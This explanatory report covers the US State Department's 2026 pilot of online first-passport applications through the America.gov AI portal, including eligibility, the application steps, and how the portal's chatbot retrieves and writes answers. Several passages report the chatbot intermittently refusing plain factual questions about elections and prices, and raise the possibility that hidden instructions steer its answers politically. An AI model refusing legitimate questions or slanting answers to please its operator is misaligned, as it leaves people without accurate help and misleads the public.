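# The US State Department's pilot of online first passport applications through America.gov

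## How did Americans get a first passport before the pilot?

In November 2026, the US State Department announced a pilot that lets some adults apply online for a first passport, starting at America.gov, the federal government's AI chatbot and service portal (Dille, *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, 2026). The department scheduled the pilot to run from November 16, 2026 to November 20, 2027 (Sanchez, *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, 2026).

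A US passport certifies its holder's identity and nationality, and federal law authorizes the Secretary of State to issue it. Before the pilot, Americans had to apply for their first passport in person. The federal advice page *Apply for a new adult passport* stated, "It cannot be done online or by mail."

The share of Americans with a passport rose from about 5 percent in 1990 to 46 percent in 2023, according to *Passport Processing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The State Department issued a record 27.3 million passports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026). For fiscal 2026, the travel company Rustic Pathways, quoting State Department statistics, reports 25.4 million passports issued and 21.7 million applications received.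 More passports were issued than applications received because one application can yield both a passport book and a passport card. The card is cheaper, but it works only for land and sea trips to Canada, Mexico, Bermuda and some Caribbean countries, according to USAFacts' *How many US passports are issued each year?*

### Citizenship and identity

Every application has to settle whether the applicant is a US citizen and whether the applicant is the person named in the papers. (A small class of noncitizen nationals can also hold passports.)

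The State Department's *Apply for Your Adult Passport*, the official instructions, lists the usual proofs of citizenship:

- a US birth certificate
- a Consular Report of Birth Abroad
- a Certificate of Naturalization or of Citizenship
- an earlier US passport, undamaged and issued for the full term of ten years (five for a child under 16)

A birth certificate must have the seal of the city, county or state that issued it, the registrar's signature, the parents' full names, and a filing date within a year of the birth. The department accepts only paper certificates, not electronic ones on a phone.

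To prove identity, the applicant shows a physical photo ID, most often a driver's license. Anyone applying outside the state that issued their license should bring a second photo ID.

A birth certificate can show that someone with a given name was born in Ohio in 1990, but it has no photograph, so it can't show that the person holding it is the person named. A driver's license links a face to a name but doesn't prove citizenship, because noncitizens can get one too. The paper process therefore requires both kinds of document, and someone at the counter compares the applicant's face with the license.

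The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2025) lists "entitlement" alongside identity and nationality, because the department can refuse a passport even to a citizen whose identity is not in doubt. According to GAO, department staff search a system called Namecheck for active warrants, fraud concerns and child abduction cases.

### Form DS-11 and Form DS-82

A person who has never had a passport applies on Form DS-11. So does an adult whose last passport is lost, stolen or damaged, or was issued more than 15 years ago or before the holder turned 16. Applicants under 18 must also appear in person, even to replace a passport they already have.

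Form DS-82, the renewal form, requires no visit. *Passports* (2026), the State Department's proposed rule on widening online renewal, lists the conditions for using it by mail. The applicant must have held a ten-year passport in their own name and been at least 16 when the department issued it. They must also apply within 15 years of the issue date and send in the old passport. Some of these people can renew online instead, under stricter conditions.

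The State Department receives more DS-11 applications than DS-82 renewals. In its 2025 notice, it estimated about 12.7 million DS-11 applications a year, and in its 2026 proposal, it projected about 10.5 million DS-82 renewals for fiscal 2027. The DS-11 total includes children and people replacing lost passports as well as first-time adults.

A statute requires first-time applicants to verify their applications in person. The rule makes practical sense because a first-time applicant brings a certificate that the State Department has never seen, quite possibly from a county registrar. Someone who renews, by contrast, returns a passport that the department issued after its own staff had checked citizenship and identity, and the department still has the file.

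Officials gave a version of this explanation to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal agencies. In its profile *Bureau of Consular Affairs, Department of State*, from the first year of online renewal, they blamed security requirements and the difficulty of sharing data. To verify birth certificates online, the department would need agreements with thousands of localities, which Nancy Pace, its chief of customer service, called "a huge undertaking". A single federal agency issues Certificates of Naturalization, which may be part of why the pilot starts with people who have one.

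### The paper application, from form to delivery

The applicant fills in Form DS-11 on a computer and prints it single-sided, because the department rejects double-sided forms. The form must stay unsigned. The applicant also photocopies the citizenship document and both sides of the photo ID.

The applicant next needs a color photograph, which Austin Public Library tells passport customers should be two inches square. The applicant leaves it loose so the agent can staple it.

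Then the applicant takes everything to an acceptance facility, such as a post office, library or clerk's office authorized to take DS-11 applications. Some facilities require an appointment. People traveling in less than three weeks instead go to one of the State Department's passport agencies, where they need an appointment within 14 days of the trip.

An agent at the counter checks the applicant's ID, administers an oath and has the applicant sign the form. Because of this step, people could not apply for a first passport online, and applicants have to bring the form unsigned.

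For a passport book, the applicant pays the State Department $130 by check or money order and pays the facility a separate $35 execution fee, which the facility keeps to cover its costs. The department's website calls this second charge a facility acceptance fee. The Congressional Research Service breaks the $130 into a $28 filing fee, a $22 surcharge for the costs of rising demand and an $80 security surcharge. A card alone costs $30 and a book and card together cost $160, plus the $35 fee in each case. Faster processing adds $60.

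The facility mails the application to the State Department with the original birth or naturalization certificate and a photocopy of it. Delivery can take two weeks. Intake staff open the package, process the payment and enter the data, then send the application to a passport agency or center for adjudication, the decision on whether the applicant is entitled to a passport. If the application is approved, a print center in Hot Springs, Arkansas, or Tucson, Arizona, produces the passport. Mailing it out can take another two weeks. The original certificate comes back separately, up to four weeks after the passport.

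The department estimates that each applicant spends 85 minutes on DS-11, and that all applicants together spend about 18 million hours a year on it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio criticized the process at the launch of America.gov in September 2026. He said people can find plenty of information on the department's website, but when they try to apply, "that is where the maze starts" (quoted in IANS's *First US passport to go fully online*, 2026).

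### Who takes an application and who decides it

More than 7,500 acceptance facilities across the United States take passport applications. Their agents check each applicant's ID, administer the oath, collect the fees and mail the application package, but they do not decide who gets a passport.

Passport specialists at the State Department's 28 agencies and centers make that decision. A specialist reviews the identity and citizenship documents, looks for signs of fraud, and checks the applicant's details against databases, including a Social Security Administration system that shows whether the number matches the person and whether that person is still alive. Contractors handle the mail, printing and phones, but GAO notes that adjudication is "inherently governmental" work, so only State employees may do it. Officials told GAO that a specialist normally handles about 200 paper applications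 a day, or less than two and a half minutes each in an eight-hour shift.

On the ordinary route, the specialist who decides the application never meets the applicant. Only the acceptance agent, who may be a postal clerk or a librarian, meets them.

The network of passport counters is also changing. In fall 2025, according to a press report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the department began telling nonprofit public libraries that federal law barred them from serving as acceptance facilities. In July 2026, the House passed a bill that would let them serve again. The department plans to open six more passport agencies of its own between 2026 and 2028.

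### The 2023 backlog

This system became backlogged in fiscal 2023. From May through July, routine applications took an average of 10.5 weeks, compared with 5.2 weeks in the same months of 2019, and expedited applications took 6.1 weeks, compared with 2.4. Up to 3.1 million applications were awaiting a decision at the end of each of those months, compared with at most 1 million in 2019.

Travel industry groups told GAO that people delayed or canceled trips, and that travel insurance did not cover the loss. Some applicants flew to Honolulu from as far away as Maine because the passport agency there still had appointments. Others paid $175 to $350 on social media for appointments in Miami that turned out to be fake. By June 2023, callers to the passport information line waited about 45 minutes on average, according to GAO's *Passport Services* (2025), a companion report on the call center.

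GAO's account of the causes begins with a staffing shortage that developed years earlier. A hiring freeze lasted from fiscal 2017 until May 2018, and the number of specialists fell from 1,294 at the start of fiscal 2018 to 1,170 two years later. The shortage was less noticeable early in the pandemic because applications dropped to 11.5 million in fiscal 2020. When travel recovered, people who had put off applying did so. The department expected 19.9 million applications in fiscal 2023 but received 21.6 million, on top of 1.3 million still pending from the year before. The share requesting expedited service also rose, from 22 percent before the pandemic to 37 percent.

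The department had 1,212 specialists at the start of that year, and more than a fifth left during it. Many of those who quit were experienced, and a new hire needs about 16 months to become fully productive.

Technology problems made things worse. The databases that specialists rely on kept failing, and the department estimated that one month's outages at a single center reduced its output by 68,000 passports. An early trial of online renewal also took up staff time and slowed their work.

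Paper applications were also difficult to store and process. At the National Passport Center in New Hampshire, managers called the fire marshal to make sure the floor would not collapse under the boxes of applications. Officials sometimes sent work to whichever office had storage space, whether or not it had staff available. Earlier, during the pandemic, specialists on health leave could not help from home because the paper files were in the office.

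The delays also caused further delays, because specialists stopped adjudicating applications to answer inquiries from congressional offices. These offices sent the department 525,036 inquiries on behalf of constituents in 2023, more than four times the total for 2017 through 2019 combined.

GAO drew much of this account from State Department officials and internal memos, so it is partly the department's explanation of its own failure, although the data on volumes and waits support it. The evidence suggests that the main problem was that the department had too few trained people for the number of applications. An online form would not have fixed that, but it could have dealt with the boxes and perhaps let the department move work to wherever specialists were free.

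The department shortened waits mostly by adding labor. Specialists worked more than 250,000 hours of overtime in the fiscal year, managers and headquarters staff adjudicated applications for at least part of each week, and contractors took over some of the counters. In December 2023 the department announced that waits were back to prepandemic levels. By July 2024 it had 1,540 specialists.

The State Department's longer-term modernization plan, the Transformation Roadmap, aims to make the process completely electronic by 2030. GAO was not fully satisfied with the plan because, in December 2024, only 24 of its 83 projects had milestones and the department had not worked out the total cost. In the department's authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress required it to pursue online applications for most people, including adults applying for the first time.

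### Waiting times in 2026

The passport delays of 2023 had ended by the time the pilot opened. The department's published processing times in 2026 are four to six weeks for routine service and two to three weeks for expedited service. In a June 2026 report to Congress, it said it was meeting those times and credited wider use of online renewal and an increase of more than 32 percent in adjudicating staff since January 2022. This is the department's own assessment, but it seems to have issued the record 27.3 million passports of fiscal 2025 without a repeat of the 2023 delays. Federal News Network's *Passport demand is ‘magnitudes’ higher, but State Dept isn’t seeing backlogs* (2025) described heavy demand and no backlog that summer.

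The published times don't include mailing. An application could take up to two weeks to reach the department, and the passport up to two more to come back, so a routine applicant using the paper process could still wait eight to ten weeks after applying at the counter.

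## Who can use the pilot, and what happens at each step?

For now, the pilot lets only some adults submit Form DS-11 online without appearing in person. The State Department set out the terms in Public Notice 13173, published in November 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Sanchez's article for CubaHeadlines, a news site for Cuban readers, is the fullest press account of those terms. It is a summary, so the notice may clarify some of the points it leaves open.

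### Who qualifies

Applicants must be at least 18 and living in the United States. New citizens can apply for a first passport if they prove their citizenship with a Certificate of Naturalization, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) issues to immigrants when they naturalize. The pilot is also open to people who once held a valid passport but don't qualify to renew with Form DS-82.

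The pilot is also open to these former passport holders, although headlines such as Dille's describe it as a service for first-time applicants. For example, a 30-year-old whose only passport was issued in childhood would qualify. Sanchez doesn't say whether people with lost, stolen or damaged passports qualify.

Someone born in Ohio who had a passport at age ten can apply online now, but a neighbor born there who never had one can't, because the first phase doesn't accept birth certificates. Most Americans are citizens by birth, so most people who need a first passport probably still have to apply in person.

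Later phases will add people with a certified US birth certificate, a Certificate of Citizenship or a Consular Report of Birth Abroad, as well as applicants outside the United States. Sanchez gives no dates for these phases. Americans abroad also cannot yet renew their passports online, though the State Department proposed in August 2026 to allow it.

Federal agencies already hold records on both starting groups, but this can't fully explain why those groups go first. USCIS also issues Certificates of Citizenship, and the State Department issues Consular Reports of Birth Abroad, yet people with those documents have to wait. Perhaps the department wanted to begin with as few types of document as possible. The drawback is that good results with naturalization certificates would show little about how well the process would work with birth certificates, which are harder to verify.

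Anyone who is under 18 or needs to submit an affidavit or a court order cannot use the pilot and must apply on paper. The court-order rule probably excludes some people whose documents show different names, because many legal name changes involve a court order.

Applicants also need an ID accepted by Login.gov, the government's sign-in and identity-checking service. This can be a current US passport book or card, or a driver's license or ID card from a state, the District of Columbia or a US territory, but not a digital license on a phone. Almost everyone will need a physical license or ID card, because first-time applicants have no passport and most former holders have an expired one. An 18-year-old whose five-year child passport is still valid would be an exception.

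Sanchez gives no estimate of how many people all this covers.

### When it starts

The November 16 opening date comes from Sanchez's article, published two days earlier. Other statements from officials suggest a later start. Mary Bati is the chief information officer of the National Design Studio, the federal team that launched America.gov, and has spent 19 years at the State Department. In an interview reported in FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), she said people could expect online applications to start to "come live in December of this year".

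*Estados Unidos renovará el diseño de su pasaporte* (Anguiano Monárrez, 2026) reports that the State Department's outreach site, ShareAmerica, also gave December. The article appeared the day before the pilot's reported start.

A date in a formal notice deserves more weight than one given in an interview, but both could be right. The notice may set the period in which the department can accept these applications, and the wider public may be admitted some weeks after it begins. No report of a completed application has surfaced to confirm the November date.

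According to Anguiano Monárrez, ShareAmerica also claimed that most first-time applicants would be able to apply online. That can't be true of the first phase described in the notice, which excludes people with birth certificates.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Miami took the Oath of Allegiance in October 2026. She has a Certificate of Naturalization, a Florida driver's license and a Social Security number. With the certificate, she can apply for a passport. Qiu (2025), in *U.S. Passport Application Steps for Naturalized Citizens*, calls this one of the first practical steps many new citizens take.

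An applicant starts at America.gov by answering questions to find out whether she qualifies. It is unclear whether these questions appear in the chatbot or in an ordinary web form. IANS quoted Rubio as saying that the portal "walks you through every single step", which could describe either a conversation or a series of web pages.

A form with fixed rules gives the same result for the same answers, while a chatbot writes each reply anew and can get one wrong. The conditions are simple enough for a fixed form. If the system wrongly turned her away, she would make an unnecessary trip to the post office. If it wrongly let her through, an official might notice the mistake only after she had done all the work and possibly paid.

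**Identity.** America.gov then sends her to Login.gov to verify her identity. She presents her license, enters her Social Security number, confirms her address and takes a liveness check, an automated test that a real person is in front of the camera.

Software does most or all of the identity check. At a counter, an agent would have looked at the applicant and her license. Whether software can do that as reliably depends on the error rates of face and liveness checks. Sanchez doesn't explain what happens if the software rejects a genuine applicant, or whether a person can step in.

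The connection between the two sites is also new. An executive order issued with the launch of America.gov made Login.gov its sign-in service, but in an interview FedScoop reported on November 5, Bati still described the integration as "one of the biggest things" in the portal's second phase. The pilot reportedly started 11 days after that report.

Back at America.gov, the applicant reviews her biographical data. The word "review" suggests that Login.gov passes some of it along, so she may not have to retype her name and date of birth. She adds her USCIS registration number, an emergency contact and her occupation.

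An ordinary web form could handle this step, and Sanchez doesn't mention a role for the chatbot in it. The form filler for paper applications doesn't save what people type, according to the State Department's *Privacy Act Statement*. In the pilot, the answers should reach the department as data, so its intake staff wouldn't have to enter them.

The biggest gap in the public account is how the department examines proof of citizenship. Sanchez describes the certificate as her proof, but she doesn't explain how the department examines it.

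An official or a program might use the registration number to find her naturalization record at USCIS. She might instead upload a scan, but that alone would be much weaker evidence than a check against USCIS records, because an official can't feel the paper or hold it up to the light. Either way, she could presumably keep the original at home, which would help because she may have no other proof that she is a citizen.

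**Photograph.** The applicant uploads a passport photo. When someone applies in person, the agent can spot an unusable photo. It isn't clear whether software or an official checks the photo in the pilot, or whether the applicant would learn of a problem in time to retake it on the spot.

**Oath.** Finally, the applicant records a video of herself declaring, under penalty of perjury, that everything in the application is true. An official watches the recording later, instead of an agent hearing the oath at a counter. This raises the legal question of whether a recording satisfies the law's requirement to verify a first application in person. Sanchez doesn't describe how the applicant signs the application, but the department warns that nobody else may sign or submit it for her.

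**Payment.** She pays $130 plus the $35 execution fee for a passport book, the same $165 total as at a counter. The pilot involves no acceptance facility, but the department says the execution fee still applies because its staff must review the recorded oath and the identity evidence.

The pilot may save the applicant a trip, some photocopying and perhaps the price of a photo, but it won't lower her fees. Sanchez doesn't say when or how the applicant pays, or whether she gets any money back if the department sends her to the paper process.

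### What officials still do

After the applicant submits the application, "a passport agent" reviews the video and other materials before processing it, according to Sanchez. Clerks who take paper applications are also called agents, but the pilot doesn't involve an acceptance facility, so the reviewer is presumably a State Department employee.

Bati told her interviewer that the National Design Studio and the chatbot are not "adjudicating passports", and described America.gov as a "doorway" to systems that the State Department hosts. This fits the existing rule that only the department's employees may decide who gets a passport. The available evidence suggests that AI may help the applicant find and start the application, and face-checking software helps verify the applicant's identity, but an official decides whether to issue the passport.

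It is less certain whether that official sees only a notice from Login.gov that she passed, or also the image of her license and the picture from the liveness check. The department's reason for keeping the $35 fee refers to reviewing identity evidence, which suggests that reviewers get more than that notice. If they get the images, they could compare her license, her passport photo and the liveness picture. Otherwise, they would be relying on Login.gov's software for the comparison that the agent at the counter used to make.

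The pilot also removes the in-person meeting with the applicant, but the person deciding her application may be able to watch her speak, which a specialist handling a paper application can't do. This could help an attentive reviewer notice, for example, that she seems to be reading under someone else's direction.

Specialists, however, normally have less than two and a half minutes for each paper application. If the declaration ran for 30 seconds, watching it once would take about a fifth of that time. The department might save time elsewhere, since nobody would have to open envelopes or move boxes of files, but this would mostly help the staff who handle the mail, not the specialists.

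Once an official approves the application, the department mails the passport to the address she gave.

Sanchez doesn't give a processing time for the pilot. If online applications take as long as routine paper ones, the woman in Miami would have her passport in six to eight weeks at most, including delivery, because her application wouldn't have to travel by mail. Sanchez also doesn't say whether applicants can order a passport card or pay for faster service, so applying this way would be risky for someone traveling soon.

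Sanchez also does not mention a cap on the number of applicants. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published figures on how many people have applied, failed the identity check or received a passport.

### How the pilot compares with Rubio's promise

At the launch of America.gov on September 29, 2026, Rubio said Americans would be able to apply for a first passport "entirely online" starting in 2027, but he gave no precise date. IANS quoted his description of what would disappear: "No printing forms, no drugstore hostage photo, no appointment, no line."

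The pilot appears to deliver most of that list for the people it admits, and earlier than he said. They apply without printing anything or visiting an office, and they upload their own photo. The process has not yet changed for Americans who have only a birth certificate.

Rubio also promised to eliminate paid middlemen. He complained that the complexity of the current process had created an entire industry (Rodriguez, 2026, *Marco Rubio Unveils Major Changes for U.S. Passport Process Starting in 2027*). Europa Press (2026), in *EEUU permitirá solicitar el pasaporte íntegramente por Internet a partir de 2027*, reported that one of the plan's aims is to curb such businesses.

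The pilot's design could make it harder for companies to apply on a customer's behalf, because a company can't easily take the customer's liveness check or recite the customer's oath, even if it can fill in the form. A company could still charge for coaching applicants, and a fake website could collect Social Security numbers without submitting anything. The department warns that sites offering to sign or submit applications for people may be fraudulent.

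Early reactions were mostly to the plan for the service. In October 2026, before anyone could have used it, *Big Changes Are Coming for U.S. Passports* (Price, 2026) described "resounding approval" for online applications and mixed reviews for a planned redesign of the passport. Public-sector technologists were more cautious about America.gov as a whole. According to FedScoop, they said its success would depend on whether it could securely make services easier to reach, and that the chatbot could not yet do this.

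Bati has since given a more specific official target, saying that the "vast majority of Americans" would be able to apply online by the end of 2027. The notice commits the department to much less. According to Sanchez, its aim is to gather information for a possible move to permanent online DS-11 applications, so the department could still decide against the move.

Bati's target also leaves little room for delay, because the department has about a year to start accepting birth certificates online and then make that option widely available. The pilot ends on November 20, 2027, so unless the department extends it, a permanent system would have to be ready within the following six weeks.

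## What is America.gov, and how far can its answers be trusted?

Applicants reach the pilot through America.gov, which was seven weeks old when the pilot reportedly opened. Anyone can use the site's chatbot without applying, so many people will probably ask it which form they need or how long a passport takes before they see an application page. A wrong answer could delay them by weeks.

### Where America.gov came from

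Presidents of both parties have complained about the problem America.gov addresses. In December 2021, when Joe Biden signed an order on government services, a White House *Fact Sheet* (2021) described "a tangled web of Government websites, offices, and phone numbers". In August 2025, Donald Trump's order *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025) cited the time Americans lose trying to navigate outdated systems.

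Trump's order created the post of Chief Design Officer and the National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and technologists. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order, the studio's job is to cut duplicated design costs and make government services easier to use. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, is the Chief Design Officer and led the work on America.gov.

The State Department already had plans for its own chatbots. In its customer-service plan, the *2024 HISP CX Action Plan* (2024), the Bureau of Consular Affairs, which issues passports, promised two trials in 2025: an AI chatbot for travel information on the department's website, and a chatbot and live webchat for passport questions. The bureau explained that people with passport questions mostly phoned, which could mean long waits and inconsistent information. It isn't clear whether either trial reached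 the public.

Trump launched America.gov in Washington on September 29, 2026, and signed an executive order calling it "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). The National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, operates it.

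### Which AI models it uses

According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, Gebbia told CNBC at the launch that America.gov uses the AI models Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Google confirmed its part in a blog post, and Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, describes the company as a technology partner. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, points out that the site doesn't prominently identify its models.

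Press accounts of the launch don't give version numbers or explain how the site divides questions between the two models. Both details matter for judging the site's accuracy. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version can make different mistakes, so a test from September may not apply to the chatbot that a passport applicant uses in December. In the launch order, Trump promised that the portal's AI would be accurate, reliable and transparent. Users who can't tell which model wrote an answer might reasonably question the AI's transparency.

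The site advertises that it turns "29,000 websites into one", while Oberoi writes of more than 29,000 official sources. A website can hold thousands of pages and a source might be a single page, so the two descriptions could mean very different amounts of material. For passports, the total hardly matters because a few State Department pages contain most of what an applicant needs. How soon the chatbot picks up a change to one of those pages is more important.

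### What it did at launch and what came later

At launch, America.gov only provided information. Oberoi writes that the chatbot could explain how to claim Social Security retirement benefits but couldn't file the claim. People could type a question or speak it in English, Spanish or French, ask follow-up questions, and rate the replies. They could also upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask what it meant. None of this required an account.

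The chatbot also had limits on what it would answer. Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?" The reply began with a disclaimer that the chatbot could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described some methods that families typically use. Some passport questions also come close to legal advice. For example, whether someone born abroad to an American parent is a citizen can depend on dates and on where the parent lived. Refusing to answer might be safest, but it would leave people without help on one of the hardest parts of a first application.

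The site promised that users would be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. Its examples included applying for a passport, enrolling in Medicare and finding a federal job. Gebbia called this a move "from answers to actions". The launch order gave the White House budget office 90 days, until December 28, to tell agencies how to connect their services. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

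The passport pilot reportedly opened six weeks before that deadline, so it is an early exception and weak evidence of whether other agencies are ready. The chatbot and the application are probably separate parts of the portal, since the State Department hosts the systems behind the application.

### How the chatbot produces an answer

America.gov's designers advertise that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources." That would be better than a language model answering passport questions from its training alone, because what a model learns in training has a cutoff date and no source attached.

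The usual technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first looks up documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The details of America.gov's own system aren't public.

Before anyone asks a question, the software copies the source pages, cuts them into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs, and stores the passages in an index. It often also converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.

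When someone asks a question, the software searches the index for matching words, similar meaning or both. Searching by meaning lets "my passport ran out" find a page that uses only the word "expired". The search may return hundreds of passages, so the software ranks them and keeps a handful.

The model then receives the question, the chosen passages and a set of instructions that the user can't see, called a system prompt. These instructions might require it to use only the passages, to write plainly or to avoid certain subjects. The model writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It copies the official wording only when that wording is a likely continuation. Finally, the software adds links to the pages that supplied the passages.

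A link shows where the system looked, but the answer may not follow from that page, and readers can check only by opening it.

### How a passport answer can go wrong

Suppose a 28-year-old asks, "How do I renew my passport?" Her only passport dates from when she was 15. She can't use the renewal form, DS-82, because she was under 16 when the department issued that passport. She needs Form DS-11, which she can submit at a counter or perhaps through the pilot.

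In a search, her word "renew" best matches the renewal pages, which are about DS-82. She doesn't mention how old she was when she got the passport. The site tells users, "The more specific you get, the better we answer", but she wouldn't think to mention her age at the time unless she knew it mattered, so a well-designed chatbot would ask for it.

If the software cuts the page in the middle of the list of conditions for DS-82, it could select a passage for the model that includes the condition that she must apply within 15 years but not the one about her age. She meets the 15-year condition, so an answer based on that passage would tell her to renew.

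An official page can also be out of date. The federal advice page that said people couldn't apply online for a first passport was correct until the pilot, but is now wrong for many newly naturalized citizens. If the chatbot's index still holds the old text, the chatbot could summarize the page faithfully, link to it, and still give the wrong answer. Instructing the model to stick to its sources doesn't help with this error and may make it worse.

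Even when the model has the right passages, it can leave out a caveat when it writes the answer. For example, the State Department's published processing times don't include mailing time. An answer of "four to six weeks" would quote those times accurately, but a person leaving in seven weeks who relied on it might not get the passport in time.

How much harm these errors do depends mostly on whether a later step catches them. If the 28-year-old mails in DS-82, her package may take two weeks to arrive. Department staff should then notice the mistake from her date of birth and the issue date, and someone has to tell her. As of 2024, the Bureau of Consular Affairs could request more information from applicants only by mail, although it planned to test email. She could easily lose a month before starting again on the right form.

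If the chatbot wrongly tells a naturalized citizen that he must apply in person, probably nobody will notice. The agent at the counter will accept his application because it is valid, and he will lose an afternoon and the cost of some photocopies. The error won't appear in the pilot's statistics because he never entered the pilot.

The seven-week traveler also discovers her mistake only when her passport hasn't arrived. She may then have to pay for faster service or find an appointment at a passport agency in the last two weeks before her trip.

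A State Department employee still decides every application, so a wrong answer from America.gov can't by itself get anyone a passport. This review protects the government better than it protects applicants, who suffer nearly all the harm from bad advice.

### What journalists found when they tested it

Most of the published tests concern politics. On launch day, the news agency AFP asked the chatbot whether there had been widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election. It replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A day later, it refused to answer the same question, saying, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." Yet that day it still answered a question about whether inflation under Biden had been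 the worst ever, citing the official price index to say that it hadn't.

In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) tested the America.gov chatbot on several of Trump's claims. Asked about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, the chatbot replied that they had "not fallen sharply since January 2025". By the afternoon it was refusing the question, but by the evening it was answering such questions again. It also correctly rejected claims that the United States requires 72 childhood shots and that Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs.

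One of Legum's examples shows how a sourced answer can be right but incomplete. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot cited 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law written for family farmers and fishermen. That number covers only one of Biden's four years in office, and farms can also file under other chapters. Trump's claim is still far off, but 139 understates the total.

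The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined the first day's answers and concluded that they were generally evidence-based and backed by government records, even where those records contradicted the administration. AFP's report quotes this conclusion but does not include the number of questions it was based on.

The inconsistency of America.gov's answers is easier to document than their accuracy. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes how reporters at the news site Axios asked the same questions from different places on Wednesday, September 30. At about 9:15 a.m., Lotz asked who won the 2020 election, and the chatbot refused to answer. It also refused to answer a colleague in New Jersey but told another in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, changing the wording of the question changed the result. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz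 was getting answers again.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, offered Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may be close to what the model treats as too political, so chance could decide whether the model treats it that way. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. America.gov may also reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, though this could only prolong a difference that had another cause. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might explain the difference, but added that the site's hidden rules could also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants.

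GSA didn't immediately respond when Axios asked about those rules. The White House replied that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The refusals began and ended within hours, which could have resulted from changed instructions, chance, or both. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the settings.

A question about Form DS-11 is much less likely to trigger a political refusal. The more relevant finding for passports is that two people could ask the same question on the same morning and get different answers, and each would see only their own.

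At least one answer doesn't come from an official website, despite the site's claim that they all do. Stan reports that anyone who typed "play Minecraft" received a rewritten version of the video game's closing poem, with the player turned into a "constituent". This seems to be a deliberate, harmless joke.

Gounder, a physician, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for the CBS News piece *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, and found some of the answers right and some wrong. This test is closer than the election tests to what a passport applicant needs, because people act on health advice, but government health pages are politically disputed in a way that passport instructions mostly aren't.

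Nobody appears to have published a test of the chatbot's passport answers. Oberoi used a question about passport renewal as an example and showed the chatbot's reply with its sources, but did not check the reply against the rules. A useful test would include a few hundred questions with known answers, many involving exceptions to the rules, with each question repeated on different days.

### Results from other chatbots

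Other government chatbots have failed on questions their makers should have expected. CalMatters' *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) describes a test of the chatbot at Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency. When reporters asked who issues evacuation orders, the bot sometimes answered correctly that law enforcement does and sometimes said it didn't know. It also couldn't provide evacuation orders for particular fires, although an agency official agreed that the public could reasonably expect it to.

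About four people tested the Cal Fire bot before its release, using questions they thought the public would ask. The agency later searched real questions for gaps. America.gov's operators could do something similar with user ratings, but a rating records whether someone liked an answer, not whether it was correct, and the woman told to renew with DS-82 might well give hers a thumbs up.

A chatbot can also fail when a question is unusual. A Los Angeles Times story on Magzter describes a former Social Security employee who phoned the agency about preventing overpayments to his son and reached an AI chatbot. Whatever he asked, it gave stock answers to general questions, until it malfunctioned and he got through to a person. Former officials and longtime observers told the paper that the agency had introduced the chatbot even though testing had shown it wasn't ready.

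America.gov also has a simpler predecessor, a chatbot called Sam, which the team behind USA.gov, an older federal information site, put on three of its pages in February 2019. Staff drew a flowchart of every possible path and wrote all of Sam's replies in advance. *Breaking into artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that more than 4,000 people used Sam in a little over a month, and that 78 percent were able to ask their question and get an answer. That figure counts everyone who reached the end of a path, whether or not the information they got was right. Staff could read and correct every reply Sam could give, but America.gov's operators can't do the same because its model continually writes new ones.

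### The argument over a single front door

The case for one conversational entry point is that people know what they want to do but not which agency, page or form they need. A man whose childhood passport has expired thinks he is renewing it, but the official system has a different name for what he needs. He would have to guess that name to use a search box, whereas a chatbot lets him describe his situation in his own words, or say it aloud in Spanish, at any hour and without waiting on the phone. Trump argued at the launch that the alternative was a maze of tens of thousands of websites and more than 10,000 forms.

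U.S. Digital Response, a group that helps governments with technology, argues by contrast in *What is a chatbot, anyway?* that chatbots are "usually the wrong solution to the problem". It reports receiving many requests for them and thinks governments tend to choose the tool before they understand what people need. This objection has some force for passports. A page with five fixed questions could reliably tell almost anyone whether to use DS-11, DS-82 or the pilot. If the official instructions are confusing, the department could rewrite them, which would also help people who never use the chatbot.

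Supporters can reply that a questionnaire helps only people who find it, that someone has to build one for every service, and that people's problems often involve several agencies. A newly married woman, for example, may need to change her name with Social Security and on her passport. This is a good argument when people need to find the right page, but a weaker one when they need to know whether they qualify, because those rules are short and a mistake has serious consequences.

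A second dispute is about control over the answers. A mistake or political instruction on one of thousands of separate websites affects only that site's visitors, while a single chatbot's hidden instructions can affect what the public learns from all of them. Lotz makes this point about answers that carry the government's authority. The assurance on the site that "third parties" never influence its accuracy doesn't cover the White House, which built the site.

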